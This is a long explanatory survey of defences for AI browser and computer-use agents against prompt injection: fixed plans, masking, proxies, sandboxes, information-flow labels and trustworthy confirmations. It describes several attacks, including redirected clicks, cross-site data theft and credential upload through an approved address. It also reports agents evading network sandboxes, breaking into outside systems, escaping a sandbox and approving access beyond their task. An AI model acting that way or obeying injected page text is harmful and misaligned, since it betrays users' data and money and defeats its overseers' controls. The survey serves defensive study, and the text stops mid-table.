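The detection rates don't show which check is better, because the second one faced a more advanced attack. The samples are also small, so 5 out of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But with either check, the agent stopped on three of eight harmless browser tasks, and a false alarm rate that high would make it hard to use. Nearly all the false alarms came from mistaking a genuine cookie notice for a fake.

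Foerster and colleagues also tuned the second check to strongly favour security, which caused many false alarms, but an attack that altered an image's pixels still got through. The perception model's output included a plausible reason for its wrong choice, so the checking model did not flag it. The attack required access to the perception model's internals, which anyone can get for an open model such as UI-TARS. The researchers did not try to fool several perception models at once.

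A convincing imitation can also mislead both checking models for the same reason, and an attacker who controls part of a page may control what appears in its code as well as on the screen. Running both models more than tripled CaMeL-NOVA's token use and cost.

### Why a click is hard to check

The original CaMeL and FIDES limit what false data can do by setting policies on their tools, such as a rule against emailing addresses the user doesn't trust. Software can enforce that rule because an email tool takes the recipient as a separate value.

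A click specifies only a pair of coordinates, so a policy that bans or allows clicks at one point treats a "Cancel" button there on one page the same as a "Pay now" button there on the next. Typing is nearly as ambiguous, because the same digits can be a phone number in one field and an amount of money in another.

A fixed plan can specify which button to click, but it still relies on the perception model to find that button. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) exploited this on an imitation of a discussion site. The user had asked the agent to upvote a particular post, and the plan correctly specified that post's upvote button. Hostile content on the page made the perception model return the location of the downvote button on a different post. The agent clicked it in four runs out of five.

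The agent took the right branch and executed the right line of the plan, so this was not branch steering. Choudhary and colleagues compare it to corrupting a function pointer, the stored address of a function that a program will call. The line that makes the call stays the same, but the program runs a different function.

In ordinary software, control-flow integrity restricts where such a call can go. CaMeL-NOVA has no comparable restriction on where a click can land. Foerster and colleagues also call their guarantee control-flow integrity, but it covers only which lines of the plan run, not which buttons those lines press. On the hotel's page, a click meant for the Book button could open any link in view, including one to the user's messages.

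### Giving actions a checkable meaning

One solution is to translate an agent's actions into named functions. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents CSAgent, which does this for clicks, typed commands and calls to other software. A service in the operating system then checks each function against rules that developers and administrators wrote in advance. A rule about deleting files could therefore apply whether the agent clicked a button or typed a command. But the rules are difficult to write in advance, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the user wants at the time.

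*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise argues that policies should relate actions by their effects. A click and a typed command can look different yet change an application in the same way. If a policy depends on how an action looks, the agent may be able to do through one interface what the policy forbids through another.

For websites, software can also check the request that a click sends to the site's server. Zingrillo and colleagues do this in an agent called COBRA. Its planner writes a branching plan before seeing any untrusted content, as in CaMeL-NOVA, but also attaches limits to each branch. A separate program, the proxy, intercepts every web request and compares it with the limits for the current branch. When the agent moves to another branch, the old permissions expire.

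By default, the proxy restricts only which sites the agent can contact, so it can't distinguish a search from a booking on the hotel's own site. A more detailed check requires a user-approved sitemap, which describes the site's operations and the fields each one uses. With a sitemap, the booking branch could allow only one type of request, with the right dates and a total of at most €300.

Such a limit would stop the €480 booking if the request included the price. If the request contained only a room number and dates, the proxy would have no price to check. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA doesn't establish whether a branch's condition is true. When the user's permission depends on something that only untrusted content can establish, COBRA is supposed to ask the user before it commits to the plan. COBRA also doesn't count permitted requests, so the limits alone wouldn't prevent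 two identical bookings.

None of the attacks in STEER-Bench succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. When the researchers switched off whichever protection an attack was meant to test, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded. This shows that the protections work, but the researchers designed the benchmark around those same protections, so it is unlikely to reveal a type of attack that COBRA doesn't cover. COBRA's results on four benchmarks from other groups, where it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks, are better evidence.

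COBRA's proxy monitors only web requests and calls to external tools, so it can't detect a click that deletes a file on the user's own computer. This limitation matters less for an agent confined to a browser than for one that operates a whole desktop.

### Hiding strangers' text from the model that clicks

Another approach is to keep hostile content away from the models that choose and locate the target. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent that sees the page with untrusted regions covered. When the agent needs information from a covered region, it asks a separate model a question and specifies the type of answer, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Because the answer is restricted to that type, a hostile review can make it false but can't use it to pass written instructions to the agent.

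Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues built, also controls how the agent uses the answer. For the hotel task, each step would work roughly like this:

1. A browser extension covers the guest reviews and other content from strangers with numbered placeholders.
2. A model looks at the rest of the page and writes a short program for the next action. The program can include questions about the covered regions and specifies what to do with the answers.
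3. A separate model reads those regions and answers the questions.
4. Ordinary software runs the program to get one action, such as clicking the Book button.
5. Another model finds the button on the covered screenshot, and the software checks that it is a suitable target before clicking.

The requirement for the last step is:

*target(ground(a, T, U)) = d*

Here *a* is the chosen action, *T* the trusted part of the screen and *U* the untrusted part. The function *ground* turns the action into a click, *target* gives the object the click reaches, and *d* is the intended object. The equation has to hold whatever *U* contains. Secure-CUA's locating model never receives *U*, so a review can't redirect the click. Choudhary and colleagues prove that if every step meets this requirement and a similar one for choosing the action, the whole run meets them too.

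If the user wants to copy free text, such as a review, into a form, the software stores the text under a name and pastes it in only after the other models have chosen and found the field. In the tests, 47.6% of Secure-CUA's questions asked for free text, which the earlier masking system can't return.

On 400 web tasks, with three models and five runs of each task, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for a version of Foerster and colleagues' design. The difference between Secure-CUA and the undefended agent varied widely. On one site, Secure-CUA did better by 20.4 percentage points with Gemini 3.8 Flash, while its largest loss with Claude Opus 5 was 13.4 points. Secure-CUA averaged 426 seconds per task, about three times as long as the undefended agent.

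Secure-CUA does much better than a fixed plan because it can read the page before each step, but it has to trust part of that page. Its security depends on labels that Choudhary and colleagues wrote by hand, with 231 entries for four websites. If a label misses a region that a stranger controls, the security guarantee fails. CaMeL-NOVA needs no such labels because its planner trusts nothing on the screen.

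In the hotel example, if the price comes from an honest hotel's own site, the agent can treat it as trusted, and a guest review can't alter how the agent reads it. On a marketplace where anyone can list a room, the price also comes from a stranger, so the agent has to ask about it through the separate model, and the answer may be false. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they control how answers affect the agent, but not whether the answers are correct. They measured only ordinary performance and ran no attacks on Secure-CUA, so the case for its security depends entirely on the proof and its assumptions.

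### What a fixed plan still prevents

Even without these additions, CaMeL-NOVA confines an attacker to the steps already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues set out what different goals would require:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must already contain | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to a hostile site | A search for a routine page element | One |
| Make the task fail | A step that depends on finding something on the screen | One |
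| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that makes the transfer or submits the form | At least two that fit together |
| Leak data | A step that reads the data, then one that sends it | At least two that fit together |
| Add a new step | Nothing would be enough | Impossible |

To transfer money, the attacker also needs the agent to be logged in to the right account. Few plans both read private information and send it somewhere, so leaks should be rarer still.

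The third row may be too optimistic for some purchases. The hotel plan already includes the booking, so a single false price is enough to make the user overpay. Stealing the money would be harder, because the attacker would also have to change who receives the payment.

The plan also limits what a misdirected click can do. The attacker may be able to choose where the click lands, but the plan sets the number of clicks and what the agent types. One click on the wrong button could do harm, but writing and sending an email would take a series of actions that the hotel plan doesn't contain. If the user asks only to compare prices, the plan has no booking branch, so a false price leads to a bad recommendation instead of a bad purchase.

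## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Deciding an agent's steps in advance rules out many useful tasks. Designers can instead let the agent choose its own steps but limit what it is allowed to do. A hostile page may then deceive the agent completely and still do little harm. Operating systems, browsers and office software already have such limits, which work well when it is clear whose request the software is carrying out. That is hard to determine with an AI agent, because one model reads the user's request and strangers' text together.

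### A program with two masters

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

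The operating system checked the compiler's permissions but not the customer's. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to specify which one to use.

The obvious fixes didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes to the system folder, because some people had legitimate access to it. A list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

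Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and Tymshare gives it a separate one for the statistics file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it, so nobody has to check file names. Hardy's company built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle, and he reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on permission lists. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

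The hotel agent is also a deputy, with access to the user's email, and it reads guest reviews. But Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. An agent's model has no line of code that marks where a guest's influence begins, which is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable".

### Keeping websites apart

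When someone is logged in to a bank, the browser's same-origin policy stops a stranger's site in another tab from reading the bank's page. The browser gives every page an origin, made up of its protocol (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script on one page can read data from another only if all three match. The rule also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.

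The browser enforces the same-origin policy without judging whether a script is hostile, so disguising a malicious script as harmless doesn't help an attacker. The policy has been a foundation of web security for decades, but it has had gaps. Browsers have applied it in slightly different ways, and cross-site scripting gets around it by running the attacker's script under the victim site's own origin. Browser makers have reinforced the policy by running different sites in separate processes, which required them to rebuild some features, including find-in-page search.

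Microsoft applied a similar rule to Office documents in 2022. A macro is a small program inside a document, and attackers had long emailed people documents containing macros and persuaded them to click a button that enabled the macros. In February Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet, which Windows identifies by a mark it adds to downloads. The company began the change in April, paused it in early July after complaints, and resumed it later that month.

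The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Some of this fall came before the block reached most users, so attackers were probably also reacting to the announcement and to Microsoft's earlier decision to disable an older type of Excel macro. Over the same period, their use of other attachments, such as disk images, compressed archives and shortcuts, rose by nearly 175%. Files inside some disk images and archives did not inherit the mark. The block made one method much less useful without anyone having to recognise a malicious macro, but attackers could still switch to methods it didn't cover.

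### How AI browsers cross the boundary

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it lets a person copy text from one site and paste it into another. An agent in the browser can do the same. It reads one site as the user sees it, keeps the contents in its history, and can then type them into another.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. They built test websites and asked each agent to read and act on them. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

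| Browser | Read frames from other sites | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
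| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four of the browsers could both read another site's content and type into a page, so in those four a successful injection on one page could expose another site's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the full attack only on Atlas in agent mode, where either a page or a frame inside it could steal data from the other. They found no working injection for the other three, but they tried only simple ones. The refusals in the last column came from the models' training, so another attack might have succeeded.

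As a browser extension, Claude for Chrome had the extra power to run its own code in web pages, including in frames from other sites. Both it and Atlas in agent mode could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Anthropic blocks the extension from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

The agents' memories also carried information between sites. Comet combined facts from several sites in a later answer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a fake bank site could therefore leave a false phone number in an agent's memory without using an injection, and the agent might later give it to the user as the real one.

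The safer browsers were less useful. Firefox gave its model only the main page's text, and only after the user clicked a button to request a summary. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, while Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully. The paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner more mildly advise caution and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome.

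*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such leaks happen. In the main test, an agent first helped the user on a site with private data, such as a pharmacy account, and then worked on a page that contained hostile text. A leak counted only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). When the attacker controlled the whole second page, an online form, it did so in 29 of 30 runs. Nearly all the sites were imitations. Several of the browsers tested could read page text as well as screenshots, so the results don't show how much of the risk comes from screenshots.

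Agents sometimes leaked data without any attack. In one test, a page contained a frame from another site, and the user asked the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into the page. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, copied private data out of the frame every time. It did not leak data when it visited the two sites one after the other with no hostile text.

An agent can also grant access that may outlast the session. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes agents that only needed to read for their task, but followed injected text and approved another service's request for access. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

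### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The hotel agent needs the hotel's site, the user's dates and phone number, and a way to pay up to €300, but not access to the user's email or files.

A sandbox enforces some of this by keeping everything else out of reach. The agent could run on a separate virtual computer, in a browser with no saved passwords, with a prepaid card. For finer control, designers add a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy:

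1. Before the agent starts, the user or operator approves a policy, such as "one booking on this site, for at most €300".
2. The model requests an action.
3. The monitor compares the request with the policy.
4. If the policy allows the action, the monitor passes it on. Otherwise, it refuses.

If the guest review leads the model to try to open the user's email, the monitor blocks the action, whatever the review's wording. This guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor (complete mediation) and the agent cannot alter the monitor or its policy. The monitor must also be able to determine what an action does, which is difficult with clicks, although COBRA's checks on web requests help.

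Least privilege limits what an agent can access, but not what it does with the access it needs. An agent that is allowed to read the user's email and post on a website can post the contents of the email. Preventing this requires a rule about how information moves.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

One strict rule is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote what it reads. If *A* stands for a set of permitted actions, the agent may do only what everyone who has influenced it may do:

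*A(agent) = A(user) ∩ A(author 1) ∩ A(author 2) ∩ …*

The guest who wrote the review can look at the hotel's public pages but can't open the user's email or spend the user's money. Once the agent has read the review, it can't do those things either, so the guest gains nothing by deceiving it.

Unfortunately, this rule also stops the agent from making the booking. Almost every useful web page contains text from someone who lacks the user's privileges, so a screen-reading agent would lose most of its authority at the first screenshot. The Record, a news site, reports that David C mentioned an apparently similar solution from social media, whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

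A designer can relax the rule by splitting the work between two models, as in Willison's pattern, so that only the model that reads the reviews loses its privileges.

### Labelling the hotel's data

Information-flow control is more precise. Software attaches labels to each piece of data and updates them as the agent combines the data. Costa and colleagues use two kinds of label in FIDES. One records how far the data can be trusted, which can take the form of a list of everyone who may have written it. The other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

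*authors(x, y) = authors(x) ∪ authors(y)*

*readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

Anyone who wrote either piece may have influenced the result, and only people who may read both pieces may read it.

Suppose the user asks the hotel agent to check a bank email for the available balance before it books. The labels might be:

| Data | Possible authors | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and phone number | User | User, hotel |
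| Room price | Hotel | Everyone |
| Guest review | Guest | Everyone |
| Email from the bank | Bank | User, bank |
| All of these together | User, hotel, guest, bank | User |

Under the policy, the agent may book only if nobody except the user and the hotel could have influenced the decision, and it may send data to the hotel only if the hotel is allowed to read it.

If the model reads all four items, its next action gets the labels in the last row, and both rules block the booking. The agent can't even enter the arrival date, which the user wants the hotel to have. Blocking these actions prevents any leak of the bank email, but it also stops the agent from completing the task.

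FIDES avoids this by storing the review and the email as variables that the planner doesn't read. The planner's context then contains only the user's details and the price. The user and the hotel are that context's possible authors and its permitted readers, so the booking can go ahead.

The planner still needs to know whether the balance is high enough and whether guests complain about noise. It can get yes-or-no answers from FIDES's separate model, and FIDES records the type of each answer in its label. A policy can then make an exception for a single yes or no while rejecting free text from the same source. The exception slightly weakens protection, since the guest can still influence the choice of room and the hotel may learn that the user can afford it.

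### When everything carries every label

The last row of the table is an example of label explosion. A language model mixes its inputs, so the only safe assumption is that its output depends on all of them. After a few pages, everything the agent produces carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish between pieces of data. This largely explains why an ordinary agent completed far fewer banking tasks when Costa and colleagues enforced policies on its labels.

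Screenshots make the problem worse because one image can contain the price, the review and an advertisement, and the whole image has to carry all their labels unless software divides it first. Labelling by website separates the bank's email from the hotel's page, but it gives the price and the review the same label because both come from the hotel's site. Secure-CUA can separate the price from the review, but only with its handwritten labels for each site.

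Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS to try to limit label explosion. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes new text, SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify which earlier items the text came from, and gives the text only those items' labels. If the agent is about to enter text from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

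They scored the inferred labels by comparing the true set *O* with the inferred set *O′*:

*J = |O ∩ O′| / |O ∪ O′|*

A sentence that came only from the hotel's site would score 1 if labeled with that site alone, but 1/10 if labeled with all ten sites the agent had visited. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins. SOPGuard reduced leaks in the benchmark to zero without a significant loss of ordinary performance, and it increased running time by 2% to 6%.

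SOPGuard's result of zero leaks depends on the user reading the warning, because a transfer the user approves doesn't count as a leak. It also depends on a model that hostile text can deceive. When Wang and colleagues designed attacks to corrupt the inferred labels, leaks increased slightly. SOPGuard's failure rate has therefore been measured, but the system doesn't guarantee that nothing will leak.

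Labels also miss information that leaks through an agent's choices. If an agent reads about the user's injured knee and then asks only about rooms near the lift, the hotel can infer that the user may have trouble walking, even though the agent copied no text. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would block almost any visible action after the agent reads something private. *AgentTell* (2026) studied 9,760 sessions with six models and found that websites could infer private facts from agents' choices without injecting commands or breaking the same-origin policy.

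### Chrome's lists of sites

In December 2025, Google announced a design for Chrome's agent that limits which sites the agent can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes prompt injection as the main new threat to AI browsers and mentions user reviews as one place it can appear.

For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of sites, called Agent Origin Sets. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, the agent can read but not act on sites in one list, and can do both on sites in the other. TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* quotes Google as saying that the browser can stop data on sites outside the readable set from reaching the model. For the hotel task, the agent might be allowed to read a travel guide and to both read and act on the hotel's site. A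 hostile review could still affect the booking, but it couldn't get the agent to read the user's email, because the email site would be on neither list.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no web content, much like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

How well the lists work depends on how Chrome chooses which sites are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that Google has not made clear how Chrome decides this or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. In tests about two months after the announcement, they found that Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites. Google was introducing the features gradually, so the limits may not have been fully active in the version they tested.

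### Anthropic's sandboxes and their failures

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes limits on three products and several ways those limits failed. It doesn't cover the company's browser agent, but its lessons about sandboxes apply to any agent.

- Claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files.
- Claude Code works on the user's own computer. Its sandbox lets it read files but allows it to change only those in the project folder, and blocks the network by default. The sandbox reduced requests for permission by 84%, because Claude no longer had to ask about actions that could do little harm.
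- Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user selects. Passwords and other credentials stay outside.

In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to send out secret login keys. Claude Code sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, neither the model nor a classifier had much basis for rejecting them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have reliably prevented the leak.

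Cowork had such limits, but they failed in another case. The software could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

This is the same problem as in Hardy's compiler. The monitor checked whether Cowork could contact Anthropic, but not whose authority it was using to upload the files. Anthropic's fix also resembles Hardy's. Cowork now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's credentials no longer work. Anthropic says approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there.

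The standard components, such as the virtual machine, held up well, but the filter Anthropic wrote itself failed. Isolation also caused a problem for companies that use Cowork, because their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of what happened, but this is not live monitoring.

### Treating the model as untrusted

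*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalizes this approach, arguing that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, much as an operating system controls programs without assuming they are safe. Better models still help, but security should not depend on them alone.

The paper examines eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Code and the coding agents Devin and Cursor. In one, a web page or document planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. In another, Claude Code asked for approval for many network commands, but not for one that could send data out. In a third, a web page led a computer-use agent to run a harmful command on the machine it was operating.

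The paper's summary table lists a failure to control information flow in all eleven cases and a failure of least privilege in six, though the discussion of the ChatGPT case adds a seventh. Three cases involved actions that escaped a check, and two relied on human error. This is good evidence that the products lacked ordinary protections, but weaker evidence that those protections would have worked, because nobody rebuilt the products with them and measured the results. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven cases come from Embrace The Red, a security blog with which at least one author is affiliated, and few involve an agent that operates a screen.

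Better models reduce the need for outside limits but don't remove it. Anthropic's recent results give some support for relying on the model alone, and a model that resists nearly every attack may be enough when little is at stake. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a model has to interpret what the user meant before it can decide what to allow, and that a small change in the input can alter its decision. Anthropic itself says the model layer "can't stand alone". It reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt but 5% to 6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts.

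The opposite objection is that capable models will break out of any limits, and there is also evidence for this. During internal training and tests at OpenAI, with some safeguards off and no outside attacker directing them, agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Anthropic has also seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task.

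The paper replies that OpenAI's sandbox broke the principles it was supposed to follow. The shared service could make requests that the agents themselves could not, and it let supposedly separate agents communicate. This explains the failure but is only partly reassuring, since real systems have many shared services and OpenAI's engineers missed this one. The paper's stronger argument is that explicit limits are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. Engineers can read a rule, check the software that enforces it, and remove a permission without making some other forbidden action possible, whereas retraining a model to prevent one forbidden action doesn't guarantee that it won't start taking another.

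### Writing a policy for a vague request

A monitor needs an exact policy, but people give agents vague requests. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new job with every request and often learns what the job requires only while doing it.

Even a request as specific as "book a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night" leaves it unclear whether the limit includes tourist tax and whether the user would accept a room that can't be cancelled. If the site asks for a passport number, the agent may need a file that nobody mentioned. "Don't share anything sensitive" is even harder to interpret, because the hotel needs the user's phone number but an advertiser doesn't.

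A model can write the policy, and if it reads only the user's request, a hostile page can't influence the result. But the model can still misunderstand the request, and the monitor will then enforce the wrong policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a policy is correct if it permits exactly the same actions as the request in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can fully check this, because the request is ambiguous. The paper suggests restricting how people phrase requests, defining terms such as "sensitive" in advance, and finding ways to bound the remaining error, all of which are still research problems.

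Another approach is to predict what the user would allow. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab describes a 2026 project in which Wu, Yang and colleagues studied how people decide whether to let an agent use their data, then trained a model to predict those decisions. This could let an agent ask fewer questions, but a wrong prediction can grant access the user would have refused.

Policies also need exceptions for tasks like following the printer manual. The manufacturer could sign the manual digitally, and the policy could then give it more trust than an anonymous page. A signature shows who wrote the manual, but not whether its instructions are safe, so the monitor would still have to check each action.

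## User confirmation and displays that attackers cannot forge

No policy covers every situation, so an agent sometimes has to stop and ask the user. In tests for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's Operator paused before creating an account or sharing the user's location, and Anthropic's computer-use agent paused before accepting a site's terms of service. A pause protects the user only if the request accurately describes what the agent is about to do and the user reads it carefully. People faced misleading screens long before agents did. They often missed the deception, and the protections that worked best did not depend on anyone noticing it.

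### How hostile pages deceive people

A phishing page imitates a real login page to collect passwords. In 2006, Rachna Dhamija, Doug Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fake. The best fake fooled 90% of them. Almost a quarter of the participants ignored the address bar and the browser's other security signs.

The absence of a security sign is even easier to miss. In 2007 Stuart Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to log in to a bank's website while the researchers removed its security signs. Nobody withheld a password when the signs of an encrypted connection disappeared. The bank also showed each customer a personal picture to prove the site was genuine. When the researchers removed the picture, 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still typed their passwords.

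Some people also misunderstood the signs they noticed. A padlock in the address bar meant that the connection was encrypted, but phishing sites can easily encrypt their connections too. Google found in 2021 that only 11% of the people it studied knew exactly what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced it with a neutral icon in 2023.

Training people to recognize phishing has helped very little. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for a message failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained colleagues.

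A web page can also forge an operating system dialog, or a whole browser window with an address bar, because it can draw a picture of either. In a 2007 study of 27 people, Collin Jackson and colleagues found that such fake windows were as effective as the best other phishing technique they tested. Participants who had read the browser's help file were more likely to accept both real and fake websites as genuine.

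In clickjacking, a page hides what a click will do, so someone who means to press one button presses another, often on a different site. In 2012, Lin-Shung Huang and colleagues tested several versions on 2,064 people and found success rates between 43% and 98%. Looking more carefully would not always have helped, because the screen did not show the real target.

### Screens that web pages cannot draw on

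Operating systems defend against forged dialogs with a trusted path, a channel between the user and the system that other programs can't imitate or intercept. On Windows, Ctrl+Alt+Delete always goes to the operating system. If a user presses it before typing a password, Windows replaces any fake login screen with the real one.

Windows also protects the prompt it shows when a program requests administrator rights. It dims the screen and shows the prompt on a separate desktop, where ordinary programs can neither draw nor click. A malicious program can still display an imitation, but clicking "Yes" on it doesn't give the program administrator rights. However, the imitation could include a password field, and a user who filled it in would reveal the password to the attacker.

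Browsers similarly reserve the area around a page for the address bar and their own messages. The page can't alter that area, but it can draw a copy further down, as in Jackson's study, so the protection works only for people who know where genuine messages appear.

Websites can prevent clickjacking without any action by the visitor, but each site has to opt in. Since 2009, a site has been able to tell browsers not to display its pages inside another site's frame. If the hotel's site sends this instruction, a hostile page can't load the real booking form invisibly and lure a visitor into clicking it.

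### Security keys check the address themselves

A security key is a small device that proves a person's identity to a website. It uses WebAuthn, a web standard developed with an industry group called the FIDO Alliance. Passkeys use the same standard but are usually stored on a phone or computer. The process works like this:

1. When the user registers, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site's address. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the site.
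2. At each login, the site sends a random challenge.
3. The browser tells the key which site it is connected to, and includes the address in the data to be signed.
4. The user touches the key, which signs the data with the secret number for that site.
5. The site checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

A phishing page has a different address from the real site, so the key has no matching secret for it. Even a user who believes the page is real can't give the attacker a usable login. A one-time code sent by text message lacks this protection because a person can type it into any page.

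Google began requiring its staff to use security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account through phishing since then. Google reported in 2019 on a study of attacks on its users, in which text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks, phone prompts blocked 90%, and no users who used only security keys fell victim.

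In 2022, attackers sent fraudulent text messages to at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare, and three typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required security keys. The same attackers broke into Twilio, a communications company whose employees had also given up their passwords.

Security keys protect the login but not the session that follows, which malicious software can steal. A site may also offer a less secure way to log in for people who lose their keys. An agent that works in a browser where the user has already logged in starts after the step that the key protects.

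### What an agent's confirmation must show

Suppose the hotel agent is about to pay €480 for a room that the user expects to cost €280. If a hostile page has given the agent a false price, a confirmation message written by the agent will repeat it to the user. Copying the page's own labels into the message is no safer, so software outside the model has to determine what the action will do.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, write the usual confirmation as:

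*σ = f(ℓ, m)*

Here *σ* is the description shown to the user, *ℓ* is a label from the page and *m* is text from the model. An attacker can influence both. Their alternative is:

*σ = g(θ(a), I)*

In this version, *θ(a)* stands for the real details of action *a*, such as the recipient and amount, and *I* is the user's original instruction. For the hotel booking, the system would work roughly as follows:

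1. Before the agent submits the form, software reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself.
2. It compares them with the user's instruction and marks any outside recipient or amount that the user didn't mention.
3. The browser displays the details outside the web page, with "Deny" as the default choice.
4. If the user approves, software checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser, and stops it if either has changed.

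The final check matters because a page can change after the user has approved the action. It is just as important that no untrusted code runs before the user first agrees. Before January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. The fix was to not process those files until the user agreed.

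Irshad and colleagues tested their card in 24 scenarios. Without the card, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. However, a program simulated the user, so the experiment shows what the card makes possible for an attentive person but doesn't measure how real users would behave.

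Their agent also worked from the page's code instead of screenshots. The card relies on finding the amount in a form field, so it can't check a price that the booking request leaves out, and neither can Zingrillo and colleagues' COBRA. An agent that operates a whole desktop may be able to click "Approve" itself, so its confirmations need something like Windows' separate desktop, which an ordinary program can't operate, or a prompt on the user's phone.

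### When every detail looks correct

A confirmation request can describe the next action accurately without revealing that it is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hostile text leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. When the agent asks to send the file to the auditor, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

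Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. It uses this record to summarize the consequence of an action, for example that the attachment contains material from the full invoices. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of confirmation. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| Confirmation | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
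|---|---|---|---|
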